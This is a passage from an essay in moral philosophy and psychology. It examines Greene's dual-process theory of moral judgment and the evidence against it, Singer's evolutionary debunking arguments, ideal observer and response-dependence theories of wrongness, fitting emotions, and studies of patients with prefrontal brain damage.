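A second study, in 2004, added 32 people and looked more closely at difficult personal dilemmas, such as one in which killing a crying baby is the only way to save a group of townspeople. When participants approved of such acts, they showed more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which researchers associate with abstract reasoning and self-control. On Greene's dual-process theory, emotional processes drive characteristically deontological judgments, controlled reasoning drives characteristically consequentialist ones, and the two compete to determine the verdict. The theory also seemed to explain why some patients with damage to frontal brain areas involved in emotion approve of more sacrificial harms than other people.

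### How the findings have held up

The reaction times were misleading because Greene pooled the answers to all the dilemmas. Suppose ten people consider two dilemmas. All ten reject the act in the first dilemma after three seconds. In the second, five approve and five reject, and everyone takes seven seconds. Approvals then take 7 seconds on average and rejections only 4.3, even though approving the second act took no longer than rejecting it.

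Something similar had happened in the 2001 study. One of its personal dilemmas was about an architect who wonders whether to push his hated boss off a building. Almost everyone says no at once, and they don't have to override a calculation to do so, because there is little reason to favour the murder. Jonathan McGuire and three colleagues reanalysed the data in 2009. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) reports that the predicted pattern disappeared when McGuire's team removed the few dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of participants approved of the act. Greene and his colleagues had already acknowledged that no reliable difference remained without cases like the architect's.

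The brain scans are also weaker evidence than they seem. Quinlan and Cohen point out that the 2001 study compared brain activity between kinds of dilemma rather than between kinds of answer. It found more "emotional" activity when people read about personal harms, but it didn't show that this activity made anyone reject them. Most of the brain areas also have several functions. The supposedly emotional ones overlap with a network that is active when people's minds wander, and more recent work links that network to keeping details in mind. In the 2004 study, activity in the posterior cingulate, one of the areas associated with emotion, predicted approval of personal harms.

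Greene replied that consequentialist judgments may involve emotion too, but of a different kind. He compares the feelings behind deontological judgments to an alarm, and those behind consequentialist judgments to a currency that we can weigh against other things. Berker says that Greene's only evidence for this comparison is his own experience of thinking about the cases.

Greene and colleagues also tested the effect of distraction on moral judgment in a 2008 study. A stream of digits ran across the screen beneath each dilemma, and some participants had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. If approving of a harmful act takes mental effort, distraction should make approval slower or less common. As Greene expected, it slowed approvals but not refusals. But the distracted participants approved just as often. Greene suggested that they had overcome the distraction. The philosophers Adina Roskies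 and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objected that this explanation makes sense only if people already knew which verdict they wanted to reach.

Later results are mixed. Trémolière and Bonnefon had participants memorise a pattern of dots while they judged dilemmas. With a harder pattern, fewer people approved of killing one person to save five, but the difficulty made no difference when the act would save 500. This fits the theory if it takes little effort to see that saving 500 people is worthwhile. Tinghög and colleagues tested more than 1,400 people under distraction or time pressure and found no effect on their verdicts. Paul Rehren's 2024 meta-analysis pooled 68 effects from about 14,000 participants in such studies. The average effect was in the direction Greene's theory predicts but was not statistically significant, and the same was true of personal dilemmas alone. An earlier meta-analysis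 of response times, by Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay, found no convincing sign that people start with a fast deontological reaction and then override it.

Many people seem to reach the consequentialist verdict without any such struggle. Bago and De Neys asked participants for the first answer that came to mind, and then for a second answer after they had thought about it. If deliberation has to correct an initial reaction, people who end up approving of the sacrifice should often have rejected it at first. People moved from rejection to approval in only about 11% of the pairs of answers, and approved both times in about 74%. So nearly nine in ten of the final consequentialist answers matched the person's first response. This is weaker evidence against Greene than it appears, because some 85% of the final answers favoured the sacrifice, whereas most people reject pushing the man in the footbridge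 case. The dilemmas evidently aroused less resistance than that case does, and Greene never claimed that people who feel no resistance have to overcome it.

Christensen and Gomila (2026), in *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, offer a different explanation of the slow answers. They had rewritten Greene's dilemmas to control for whether the harm was personal, avoidable or intended, and whether the agent benefited. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they would do what was proposed. Dilemmas that drew clear refusal or clear approval got fast answers. The slow answers came in the middle of the scale, whether or not the harm was personal. Christensen and Gomila conclude that slowness indicates conflict rather than the use of a particular moral theory.

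Emotion still plays a part in their results. A separate group rated how emotionally arousing each dilemma was, and the more arousing ones drew more refusals. But personal dilemmas as a class were no more arousing than impersonal ones. Emotion can also push people towards approval. Christensen and Gomila cite a study by Ugazio and colleagues in which inducing disgust made people less willing to accept harm, while inducing anger made them more willing. They suggest that disgust inclines us to withdraw and anger inclines us to act.

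The philosopher Guy Kahane thinks that Greene's studies failed to separate whether a verdict is consequentialist from whether it is counterintuitive. In the footbridge case, the consequentialist verdict is also the counterintuitive one, so we can't tell which explains the extra effort or the brain activity. Kahane and his colleagues scanned people while they considered a wider range of cases, including some in which the consequentialist verdict is the intuitive one. For instance, most people readily approve of a white lie that spares someone pain, though a strict deontologist would forbid it. The differences in brain activity mostly corresponded to whether a verdict was intuitive, not whether it was consequentialist. If this is right, Greene's findings are about going against an intuition, which a Kantian who refuses to tell the white lie also has to do.

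Quinlan and Cohen reject the dual-process theory altogether. They object that researchers label an answer "utilitarian" or "deontological" and then treat the label as evidence of how the person reached it. Someone might refuse to push the man because a decent person wouldn't, or because they weighed the outcomes badly. They also complain that nobody has said what evidence would refute the theory. That seems too strong, because several of its predictions have been specific enough to fail. They prefer a theory Cohen helped develop, in which people make a single comparison between the values of the two options, with a bias against acting in cases like the footbridge. This accounts for many of the choices and response times, but the bias might itself come from horror at the thought of pushing a man.

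Other recent work also counts against a sharp division. In *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026) asked people how they had reached their decisions in specific dilemmas. They found that how much people rely on intuition varies independently of how much they rely on deliberation, so a person can rely heavily on both. Dual-process theories have done better on some related questions. In *The Dual Process model*, Zucchelli, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues (2025) found that distraction made people less likely to say that someone had intentionally caused a good side effect, and they interpret this as support for the classic division between fast intuition and slow reasoning. However, this finding concerns judgments about intention, which differ from judgments about whether a sacrifice is right.

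Singer can give up much of Greene's theory. His argument doesn't depend on whether refusals are fast, or whether consequentialist verdicts come from a separate system in the brain. He needs only the more modest psychological claim that people reject pushing the man largely because of how they feel about it. This is still plausible, and the link between arousal and refusal gives it some support. But he also can't easily give up the claim that their feeling responds to something morally irrelevant.

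### Does the feeling track something irrelevant?

Berker argues that we can't dismiss deontological intuitions just because they come from emotions, since many philosophers think emotions are a way of finding out what is right. He also rejects the argument that emotional reactions are rough shortcuts that often go wrong in other areas. We know that people use unreliable shortcuts to estimate probabilities because we can work out the right answers and compare, but in ethics we disagree about what the right answers are.

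Singer and Greene have a better argument if they can show that the reactions respond to a feature that plainly doesn't matter morally, such as how close the harm is. But Berker thinks this argument no longer needs the neuroscience. Its important premise is that closeness makes no moral difference, and no brain scan supports that, so we have to consult our moral judgment. If we are confident that closeness is irrelevant, we can reject any verdict that depends on it, whichever part of the brain produced the verdict.

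Greene (2010) responded in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, which he described as a work in progress. He gave a fuller answer in a 2014 essay, *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, where he accepts that we need a moral premise but denies that this makes the science irrelevant. Suppose research shows that the defendant's race influences juries in capital cases. Everyone already agrees that it shouldn't, but without the research we might not know that it does. Similarly, people who reject pushing the man don't usually give physical contact as their reason.

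This is a good reply for psychology, but less so for neuroscience. Researchers learned about juries by comparing verdicts, and they can likewise learn what affects our reactions to trolley cases by changing one detail at a time. When they do, closeness turns out to be a poor description of what matters. Berker mentions a version in which you drop the man through a trapdoor from a distance. This isn't "up close", but it passes Greene's "me hurt you" test, because opening the trapdoor creates a new threat to him. In a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, the five are sitting on a large turntable, and you can push it to swing them out of the trolley's path, but it will then crush a bystander. Pushing it is a direct and physical way of killing him, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. Greene has since conceded that his original definition of a personal dilemma doesn't work.

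Whether we should discount these emotional reactions depends partly on what they respond to. Some researchers think they respond largely to what the agent intends. The footbridge plan works only if the man is hit, whereas the turntable plan would work even if the bystander weren't. Many deontologists think this difference is important, so a reaction that followed it wouldn't count against their view. Singer's loop case suggests that intention can't fully explain the reactions, and the amount of physical force the agent uses also seems to influence people. If force explains part of the reaction, we have some reason to trust the reaction less, but not to ignore it.

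Even if the cases don't differ morally, we have to decide which verdict to change. Singer thinks we should accept pushing the man. But Berker notes that Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose articles made the trolley problem famous, came to believe that a bystander may not turn the trolley either. Someone who agrees with her can accept everything Singer says about distance and conclude that the remoteness of the switch makes a wrongful killing seem acceptable. To rule this out, Singer must also claim that one death is less bad than five and that nothing else is relevant.

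Greene also argues that we should reason out new moral problems instead of relying on our automatic reactions. This argument doesn't depend on finding an irrelevant feature. Bioethics Today's *Cognitive (neuro)science and bioethics* summarises his distinction between automatic and manual modes of moral thinking, terms taken from photography. A camera's automatic settings work well for ordinary pictures, but an unusual one may require you to adjust the camera yourself. Similarly, Greene thinks our automatic reactions are useful when evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared us for the problem, but that we shouldn't expect them to handle new problems well.

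This argument fits awkwardly with Singer's evolutionary story. If our ancestors had to deal with pushing but never with railway switches, our instincts about pushing should be more reliable, and we should instead distrust our calm about the switch. Greene can answer that people have always had good reason to be horrified at shoving a stranger to his death, but hardly any of those shoves would have saved five lives. The horror may then be sound in general but wrong in this case, as Allman and Woodward suspected of our horror at the imagined torture of a terrorist. A real bystander, though, could not be confident that the shove would save the five. As Cheung and colleagues point out, the man's body might not stop the trolley, and he might not even land on the tracks.

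### Debunking the principle behind the sums

Folke Tersman (2007), in *Fresh Air?*, thinks that Singer moves too quickly from explaining a belief to rejecting it. Someone's schooling may explain why they believe the earth is round, but that doesn't show that the belief is false. Similarly, evolution may explain why people distinguish the two trolley cases without showing that there is no difference between them.

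Tersman finds a better argument in Singer's material by comparing intuitions with testimony. After the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme was murdered, his widow, Lisbeth, picked a man out of a line-up. A court convicted him mainly on her evidence, but the Court of Appeal acquitted him. Before she saw the line-up, she had learned that the suspect was an alcoholic, and nearly all the other men in it were police officers. She might well have chosen the same man whether or not he was the killer, so her choice was no longer good evidence, even though it could still have been correct. If we would react to the footbridge case as we do whether or not pushing was wrong, our reaction isn't good evidence either. In the terms used earlier, Singer has an undercutting defeater.

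But an argument of this kind may also undercut the principle Singer himself relies on. He admits that he needs some moral starting point, and appeals to Sidgwick's principle that everyone's good matters equally. Singer doesn't think evolution produced this belief, because natural selection would favour concern for relatives, for people who return favours and perhaps for one's own group, but not for strangers as such. He cites Hume's remark that there is no such passion as the love of mankind in general. He therefore suggests that we grasp the principle by a "rational intuition", quite unlike our feeling about the man on the footbridge.

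Tersman replies that evolution isn't the only source of beliefs. Singer himself says that people may oppose suicide and euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for nearly 2,000 years. But Christianity also taught people to extend their love beyond family and tribe. In the third century, Cyprian, the bishop of Carthage, told his congregation that cherishing only their own people was nothing remarkable. Tersman adds that a universal faith had obvious attractions in the Roman Empire, where people with different gods and languages lived crowded together. We can therefore explain why impartiality appeals to us without assuming that it is correct. If such an explanation discredits the belief that suicide is wrong, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also discredit Sidgwick's principle.

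Singer could say that Christianity spread the principle but that anyone who reflects on it can see that it is true. That would be reasonable, since we also learn arithmetic from our teachers. But a deontologist can say the same about the principle that we may not kill one person to save others. Singer would then have to explain why reflection supports his principle but not the other. In 2005 he pointed to Greene's reaction times, which seemed to show that people who approved of pushing the man had felt the usual resistance and then reasoned their way past it, but the reanalysis removed that evidence.

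Sidgwick thought that reason supports both impartial benevolence and egoism, and could find no way to choose between them when they conflict. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek later argued, in a book on Sidgwick, that evolution explains the appeal of egoism but not of impartial benevolence, so we should trust benevolence. Roger Crisp (2016), in *Rossian pluralism egoism and pleasure*, replied that egoism is no more open to debunking than benevolence is. His reply has some force, because natural selection favours parents who make sacrifices for their children rather than egoists as such. A consistent egoist would make those sacrifices only if they benefited him. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, responded to Crisp and other critics and continued to defend the view that reason requires impartiality.

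Singer also wanted to discredit reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the American philosopher John Rawls. In this method, we look for principles that match our considered moral judgments, then revise the principles or the judgments until they fit together. Singer objects that there is little point in fitting a theory to judgments that are relics of our evolution. If we may discard any judgment we have reason to distrust, he says, the method is nearly empty, because it no longer requires us to keep anything. Tersman replies that the method still requires a moral belief to get its support from fitting with other beliefs. This is a substantial claim, and Singer denies it when he looks for self-evident axioms. A defender of the method can accept that closeness distorts our reactions and give them less weight, without first finding a principle immune to every such doubt.

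Singer recognises that debunking emotional reactions could cast doubt on other moral judgments too. He says that if we can't separate moral judgments with a rational basis from those we owe to evolution and culture, we are left with a form of moral scepticism, and he admits that it isn't easy to say what a rational basis would be. Greene accepted that scepticism in his doctoral dissertation, and thought we could still advocate our values and think clearly about them without supposing that they are true. But a sceptic of this kind can't say that the consequentialist verdict is correct and the emotional one mistaken. He can only recommend the consequentialist verdict, perhaps because people with different values could agree on it more easily.

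### What there is to multiply

We also need to value something before we can multiply it, as Hutcheson's heap of stones illustrated. Five deaths are more than one, but we can conclude that they are worse only if we already think a death is bad. If we learn that from grief, or from horror at the thought of dying, then the calculation depends on the sort of reaction it was supposed to replace.

Yudkowsky accepts that we need intuitions to reason about morality, and wrote that taking them all away would leave a rock, not an ideal philosopher. He wants to use some intuitions to correct others, and thinks our sense that each life matters is more trustworthy than our indifference to the size of a disaster. Greene, in his talk of a currency, also concedes that the people who do the sums have feelings about what they are adding up.

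Singer need not concede as much. He can say that we know by reason that death and suffering are bad, as Audi thinks we know that excruciating pain is a reason not to burn someone. This view is respectable, but it relies on the intuitionist's account of moral knowledge, and the experiments would do little to support it. He would also have to explain why evolution doesn't debunk the belief that death is bad, since natural selection certainly made us fear death and hate pain, even if it didn't make us care about strangers.

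People who agree that every death is bad may still disagree about what else to count. Suppose a deontologist thinks that killing a man is bad in itself, apart from the death it causes. In the footbridge case, she is comparing five deaths with one death and a killing, and she can't tell from the numbers alone which is worse. Singer will say that the killing adds nothing once we have counted the death. That may be true, but we can't discover it by arithmetic, because we have to know what to count before we start.

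## Whether moral truth depends on how people feel

Singer and the deontologist disagree about whether a killing is bad apart from the death it causes. What kind of mistake either would be making depends on what makes moral claims true. If wrongness doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, as Huemer thinks, everyone could be horrified at pushing the man off the footbridge and still be mistaken in thinking it wrong. Anyone who treats the horror as evidence must then explain why our feelings would match facts that don't depend on them. Singer's evolutionary story makes that harder, since natural selection could have given us the same horror whatever the moral facts were.

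If wrongness consists in what suitable observers would feel, the evolutionary story is less troubling. The observers presumably have human emotions, so they may share the horror, wherever it came from. The horror would be mistaken only if they wouldn't share it, for instance because it depends on ignorance or favouritism. This view guarantees some link between feeling and moral truth, but its defenders have to specify who the observers are.

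### From actual people to ideal observers

Some qualities plainly seem to depend on us. It is hard to see how a film could be funny if it could never amuse anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* gives a general formula for such qualities, which for wrongness becomes:

An action is wrong if and only if subjects S would have response R to it in circumstances C.

Whether this account works depends on how we fill in the letters. The encyclopedia gives a hopeless version, on which an act's wrongness depends on whether J. Edgar Hoover, the former FBI director, would snicker at it soon after waking up. We also can't define the observers as whoever gets the answer right, because then the two sides match by definition. A shape is circular if and only if perfect detectors of circles would believe it circular, yet its being circular doesn't depend on us. By contrast,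 we can say when something is disgusting by describing the observers as ordinary people with ordinary noses, without defining them as people who get the answer right.

Prinz argues that wrongness is more like disgustingness than circularity because wrong acts are so varied. He asks what lying, polluting, insulting and neglecting have in common besides our disapproval. A utilitarian will answer that they tend to make people unhappy. The encyclopedia replies for the sentimentalist that causing unhappiness may be what makes these acts wrong without being what wrongness is, since a Kantian who rejects the utilitarian's answer still understands the word "wrong". That is true, but it doesn't show that wrongness depends on feeling, since people also understood the word "heat" while they disagreed about what heat was.

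The simplest version of the formula appeals to what people actually feel, but it implies that a murder nobody discovers isn't wrong. So we should ask what people would feel if they knew about an act, and we have to say which people. Prinz counts an act as wrong if some observer is disposed to disapprove of it, and as right if some observer is disposed to approve. Nearly every act has both supporters and opponents, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that female genital cutting would therefore be both right and wrong. Prinz accepts relativism, on which an act can be wrong for one group and right for another. But then Ben can be right that the neighbour's conduct was wrong for him and Anna can be right that it was acceptable for her, so they have nothing to disagree about.

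We might instead appeal to the feelings of normal people in normal conditions, much as we do when we say what colour something is. This view would make general approval infallible. If most people came to approve of slavery, slavery would become right, and anyone who wondered whether their society was mistaken about it could find out by taking a poll. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad thought we should say in such a case that people had become worse, not that slavery had become right.

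Ideal observer theories are designed to allow for a majority being mistaken about what is right. On these theories, an act is wrong if a fully informed and impartial observer would disapprove of it. A majority that approves of slavery may be wrong because its approval depends on profit, or on a failure to imagine the lives of slaves. The American philosopher Roderick Firth published the best-known version in 1952, and Adam Smith's impartial spectator is a precursor.

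Suppose people's feelings changed so much that even the informed and impartial among them approved of cruelty. David Wiggins, a British philosopher, proposes that we base the ideal observer on the feelings people actually have. We then judge the imagined world by our own reactions, so cruelty there is still wrong. This gives the verdict we want, but people in that world could use the same reasoning to condemn our kindness. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* suggests that moral truths are "response-enabled" rather than response-dependent. Roughly, our feelings determine which quality we are talking about, but acts have that quality whatever we feel. We may have first identified heat by how it feels, but a stove would be hot even if nobody could feel it. This view keeps cruelty wrong but gives up much of the idea that wrongness depends on us.

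Ideal observers may also disagree with each other. One might have grown up where neighbours keep careful track of favours, and another where people give and forget. Both know everything about J.'s skylight and neither has a stake in it, but the first resents the neighbour and the second doesn't mind. If wrongness requires that every ideal observer disapprove, the neighbour did nothing wrong. If one observer's disapproval is enough, Prinz's problem returns. Perhaps we can accept that there is no answer about a stingy neighbour, but few people would accept that about slavery.

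### The Euthyphro dilemma

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. A similar question arises about ideal observers. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. We must describe the ideal observer either in evaluative terms that presuppose independent moral truths, or in non-evaluative terms.
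2. If we use evaluative terms, the theory relies on the independent truths it was supposed to replace.
3. If we use non-evaluative terms, the observer's responses are morally arbitrary and have no authority to decide what is right.
4. So the theory either defeats itself or is false.

We can't require the observer to be just, for example, unless we already know what justice is. Requiring the observer to be informed doesn't seem to raise this problem, and neither does requiring impartiality, if that means only having no personal connection with anyone involved. Benevolence is a less clear case. A psychologist could find out whether someone is benevolent without making any moral judgment, but we still need a reason to require benevolence rather than spite. If our reason is that benevolence is good, we have relied on a moral truth.

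The third premise combines two objections. One is that an observer described in non-evaluative terms might approve of terrible things, such as ethnic cleansing. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau presses this objection but admits that he has no decisive argument that such an observer must approve of them. The objection is weak against anyone who includes sympathy in the description, because an observer who shared the victims' terror would be unlikely to approve.

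The other objection is that we would have no reason to obey such an observer, even one who always gave the right verdict. The philosopher Mark Johnston points out that when we say people would value something in certain conditions, we describe their psychology without recommending the thing. Similarly, Moore would say that someone can grant that every ideal observer would disapprove of an act and still sensibly ask whether it is wrong. Defenders answer that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it is. This is a good answer to Moore but not to Johnston, because the discovery that water is H2O doesn't give anyone a reason to drink it.

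Realists who believe in independent moral facts have much the same difficulty, though. Prinz's knave didn't mind being inconsistent. If we told him that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone feels about it, he might not mind that either. A realist can say that the knave has a reason to care even if he doesn't see it, but a defender of ideal observers may want to say the same.

### Why idealise at all?

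In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch raised a different objection. If wrongness consists in an observer's responses, why should the responses of informed and impartial people count for more than those of ignorant and biased ones? To find out whether a coin is genuine, we ask an expert with a good lens rather than a drunk customer in a dark bar, because the expert is better at detecting a fact that doesn't depend on what either of them thinks. But on that view of wrongness, there is no independent fact for a better observer to detect.

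A sentimentalist might say that idealising gives more plausible verdicts, but Enoch regards this as ad hoc. We do already trust informed and impartial people more. Enoch thinks this is because we believe, perhaps without realising it, that they are better at tracking independent facts, so the practice supports his side.

Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* defends idealisation in theories of what is good for a person. Suppose Nadia wants to move to a seaside town because she imagines quiet beaches, but the town is a container port. She wants a place that doesn't exist, so we have good reason to ask what she would want if she knew what the town was like. This explains why information matters, but not why impartiality does, since a slave trader could know exactly what the voyage was like for the people in the hold and still want the profit.

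Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, gives a more general answer, which he takes from Hume and Smith. When Ben and the fisherman's granddaughter each judge courage by the strength of their own feelings, they contradict each other and can't settle their disagreement. People who act on such uncorrected feelings get into conflicts they want to avoid. Kauppinen therefore calls a point of view ideal when adopting it most reliably avoids the practical problems that uncorrected attitudes cause. He tentatively proposes that, for morality, this is the point of view of an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator with otherwise normal emotions. This account doesn't assume that there are independent facts to track. Similarly, merchants who quarrel because they each measure cloth by their own forearm can agree on a standard yard without supposing that it is the true unit of length.

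This seems a good answer to Enoch, who claimed that nobody could justify idealising without tacitly assuming independent facts. I am less sure that ending conflict requires impartiality. A caste society might be peaceful because its lowest members had learned to accept their place. Kauppinen can reply that the solution must work regardless of what people happen to want, and that this peace would end if the lowest caste began to want more. But a well-armed elite might keep order whatever anyone else wanted. Kauppinen rules this out by saying that moral evaluation also serves to satisfy more of everyone's desires. A critic will ask why everyone's desires count, and answering that everyone matters would assume the moral principle we were hoping to explain.

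### Responses that an act merits

Wiggins and the philosopher John McDowell ask what response an act merits, rather than what it would cause observers to feel. People can have a response that isn't merited, since many things amuse us without being funny, and people can blame someone who did nothing wrong. Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?*, describes McDowell's proposal as the view that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents.

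McDowell admits that his account is circular, since it explains the funny as what merits amusement, and amusement as the response that the funny merits. Kauppinen explains that defenders don't find this troubling, because they aren't trying to reduce moral qualities to anything else. They say that we can't set aside all our moral beliefs at once to choose a good judge, but we can use some of them to test others. Ben may trust his aunt's opinion of the neighbour because she is fair, and he may have learned what fairness is partly by watching her settle family quarrels. Any of these beliefs could turn out to be mistaken. This is a realistic picture of how people correct one another, but it won't help Anna if she asks what makes indignation merited.

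Rationalists can also accept that wrong acts are those that merit disapproval. A. C. Ewing, a British intuitionist, thought that whether an attitude is fitting is an independent fact that we grasp by intellect. So a sentimentalist who appeals to merit must explain merit itself in terms of human feelings.

An act doesn't always merit a response just because there is enough reason to have it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *The Strike of the Demon*, call this the "wrong kind of reasons" problem. In the standard example, a demon threatens to hurt you unless you admire him. The threat doesn't make him admirable. The same problem arises for wrongness. If the demon will kill a hundred people unless you blame the postman for delivering your letters, you have a strong reason to blame the postman, but he has done nothing wrong.

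The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson say that the right kind of reasons are those that bear on whether an emotion presents its object accurately. If a colleague gets the promotion you wanted, envy presents her in a negative light, as having something desirable that you lack. Your envy is fitting if the job really was worth having. It may still be unkind, because she is your friend, and bad for you, because it will make you miserable at work, but neither makes the promotion less desirable. D'Arms and Jacobson call it the "moralistic fallacy" to infer that an emotion is unfitting from the fact that it would be wrong to feel it. Even if a widow ought to restrain her grief because it might harm her children, her husband's death is no less sad, so her grief is still fitting.

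Yao (2023), in *The good fit*, argues that some of these inferences are sound. The philosopher Gabriele Taylor suggests that anger may always be unjustified because it is wrong to care so much about what one is due. D'Arms and Jacobson answer that this shows only that we ought not to feel anger, not that it is inaccurate. Yao finds this reading strained. Suppose Anna tells J. that it is petty to be so angry about a 150-euro diving course. She may mean that his anger is an ugly trait, but she may also mean that he exaggerates how much the money matters, which would make the anger inaccurate. On Yao's view, feeling things accurately is a moral as well as an intellectual achievement, because people often misjudge what matters through some fault of character. D'Arms and Jacobson reply to a related proposal with the case of a brave warrior who feels no fear in a battle that he must not lose, although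 the battle is dangerous. That case shows that a virtuous person may lack a feeling that would be accurate, but it doesn't show that a moral criticism of a feeling never bears on its accuracy.

Explaining fittingness as accuracy works well for envy because we can say what envy presents without using the word "enviable". Indignation is harder to explain this way. If it presents the neighbour as having wronged J., it is fitting when he did wrong J., so we can't then explain the wrong by saying that indignation is fitting. As Yao (2024) describes it in *Priorities*, D'Arms and Jacobson's recent theory deals with the values they call sentimental, such as how shameful, disgusting or amusing something is. Berker (2025), in *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*, asks why they restrict it to these values, and challenges their claim that nobody can say when fear, pride or amusement is fitting without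 referring to human responses. Fear seems a promising case for Berker, because if danger is just a risk of serious harm, fear is fitting wherever there is such a risk. *The alchemists* (2025) questions whether values can be both grounded in human sentiments and fundamental, as D'Arms and Jacobson maintain.

Kauppinen avoids the circle by explaining fittingness through the ideal spectator. He imagines that his sincere admiration of the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un would save a hundred dissidents. An impartial spectator would be glad if he felt it. But admiration moves people to imitate those they admire, and the spectator would not want him to succeed in acting like Kim. Kauppinen concludes that the admiration would be useful, and even morally appropriate, but not fitting. Brunero's *Idealization and the Wrong Kind of Reasons* offers counterexamples involving admiration, guilt and shame.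 Even if Kauppinen can answer them, his account makes merit depend on the ideal spectator, so he still needs his argument about conflict to justify choosing that spectator over any other.

### How the two debates cross

People often assume that anyone who trusts emotion must think that morality depends on it, and that anyone who prefers reasoning must think that morality is independent of us. But what makes an act wrong is one question and how we find out is another, so there are at least four possible positions:

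| What wrongness is | How we mainly know about it | Who holds the view | What most needs explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of feeling | Emotion | Roeser, Tappolet | Why emotions would match independent facts |
| Independent of feeling | Reason | Huemer, Ross | How thought alone could reveal such facts |
| Response-dependent | Emotion | Hume on one reading, Kauppinen | Whose feelings count, and why |
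| Response-dependent | Reasoning about what observers would feel | Open to any ideal observer theorist | How to predict the feelings of an observer nobody has met |

Kantians don't fit comfortably in either half of the table, since they connect wrongness with what rational agents could will, not with what anyone feels.

Tappolet accepts that a person is admirable if and only if admiration is the correct response to them. But she thinks admiration is correct because the person is admirable, not the other way round, so her view fits the idea that values are independent of how we feel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she also holds that part of having a concept such as "admirable" is realising that emotion is our standard basis for applying it. This explains why we consult our emotions when we judge people, but it doesn't show that our emotions are accurate about independent values,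 since astrologers also have a standard basis for applying their concepts.

The last row of the table is less familiar, but someone who thinks that wrongness depends on an ideal observer's feelings can find out what is wrong without having those feelings. A chef who can't stand coriander can still predict which dishes her customers will like. Similarly, a psychologist who feels nothing about J.'s neighbour might know how people usually react to ingratitude when they have the facts and no personal stake. She could infer that an ideal observer would disapprove, and conclude that the neighbour did wrong.

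Inference may sometimes be the better method. Nobody can sympathise with 500 flood victims one at a time, and our feelings hardly change as the numbers grow. An observer who did sympathise with each victim would presumably feel more for 500 than for 400. So a sentimentalist can use Yudkowsky's sums to estimate what that observer would feel, although we can only guess whether the feeling would grow in proportion to the number of victims.

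The psychologist still relies on other people's emotions, because her evidence about ingratitude comes from people who resented it. She shows at most that one person can reach a moral conclusion without feeling anything about the case. She doesn't show that a community could have reached one if nobody in it had ever felt anything.

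## Whether emotions are needed for moral judgment

Jesse Prinz imagines Mary, who grows up alone, without any moral emotions or beliefs, and then shuts herself in a study with the works of the great moral philosophers. In *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, Larsen (2020) retells the story and explains Prinz's view that Mary can learn what utilitarians and Kantians think, but won't really believe that killing someone for no reason is wrong until the thought of it disturbs her. A rationalist will say that she could believe it, and even know it, once she understood what killing does to people.

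Nobody could try this on a real Mary, but psychologists and neurologists have studied people whose emotions are unusual in more limited ways. What we can learn from them depends on what we think emotions are needed for. People might need emotions to acquire moral concepts, to make a particular judgment, to know that the judgment is true, or to act on it. Someone who learned about wrongness through guilt might still judge an act wrong without feeling any, just as a woman who learned English by ear can still read it after she goes deaf. We can learn least about moral knowledge from clinical studies, because researchers would first have to know which judgments were correct.

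### Brain damage in adults

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, helps produce emotional responses. People who suffer damage to it as adults usually keep their intelligence and knowledge of social rules, but they feel much less compassion, shame and guilt. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six such patients with twelve people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. All six patients had abnormal skin responses to emotionally charged pictures. A neuropsychologist, working from interviews and relatives' reports, rated the loss of empathy, embarrassment and guilt as severe in five of them.

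Everyone read 50 scenarios. The patients answered much as the others did in 18 non-moral cases and 11 impersonal moral ones, such as turning the trolley. The other 21 cases involved personal harm. In eight of these the harm served no greater good, as when a parent abandons a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, and all the patients and nearly everyone else refused. The patients differed from the others only in the remaining 13 cases, where opinion was divided, such as the dilemma of the crying baby and the townspeople. In those cases, the odds that a patient would approve were about 4.7 times those for a healthy person and 5.4 times those for a person with other brain damage.

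Koenigs and colleagues conclude that emotion is necessary for judgments of this kind. They suggest that the patients rely on two rules they still remember, one against harming people and one in favour of the greater good. Abandoning the baby breaks the first rule and doesn't serve the greater good, so they refuse. When the rules conflict, horror at the act holds most people back, but not the patients. This is plausible, but the patients did reach a verdict in the hard cases, so it could show at most that people need emotion to reach the usual verdict. May (2018) adds in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment* that a utilitarian would say the patients got these cases right.

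The eight easy cases, on which everybody agreed, are at least as important as the 13 hard ones. A separate group of healthy people rated the easy cases as no less emotional. So the patients rejected abandoning the baby even though they presumably felt much less about it than other people would. This counts against the claim that every moral judgment needs a normal emotional response at the time. Emotion may still play a role in learning what is right, because these patients had decades of ordinary feeling before their injuries, and their emotions were blunted rather than absent.

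The wording of the question is also a problem. The researchers asked "Would you … in order to …?", and someone can say yes to that while thinking the act wrong. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that people's answers about what they would do can differ from their answers about what is right. The patients' answers may therefore partly reflect what they were willing to do.

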